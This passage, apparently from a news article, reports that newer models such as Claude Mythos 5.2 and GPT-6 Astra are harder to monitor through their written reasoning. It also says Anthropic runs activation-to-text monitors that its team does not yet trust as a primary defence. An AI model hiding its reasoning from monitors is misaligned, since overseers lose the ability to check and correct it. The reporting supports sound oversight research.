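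Demand for such tools has since grown because models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
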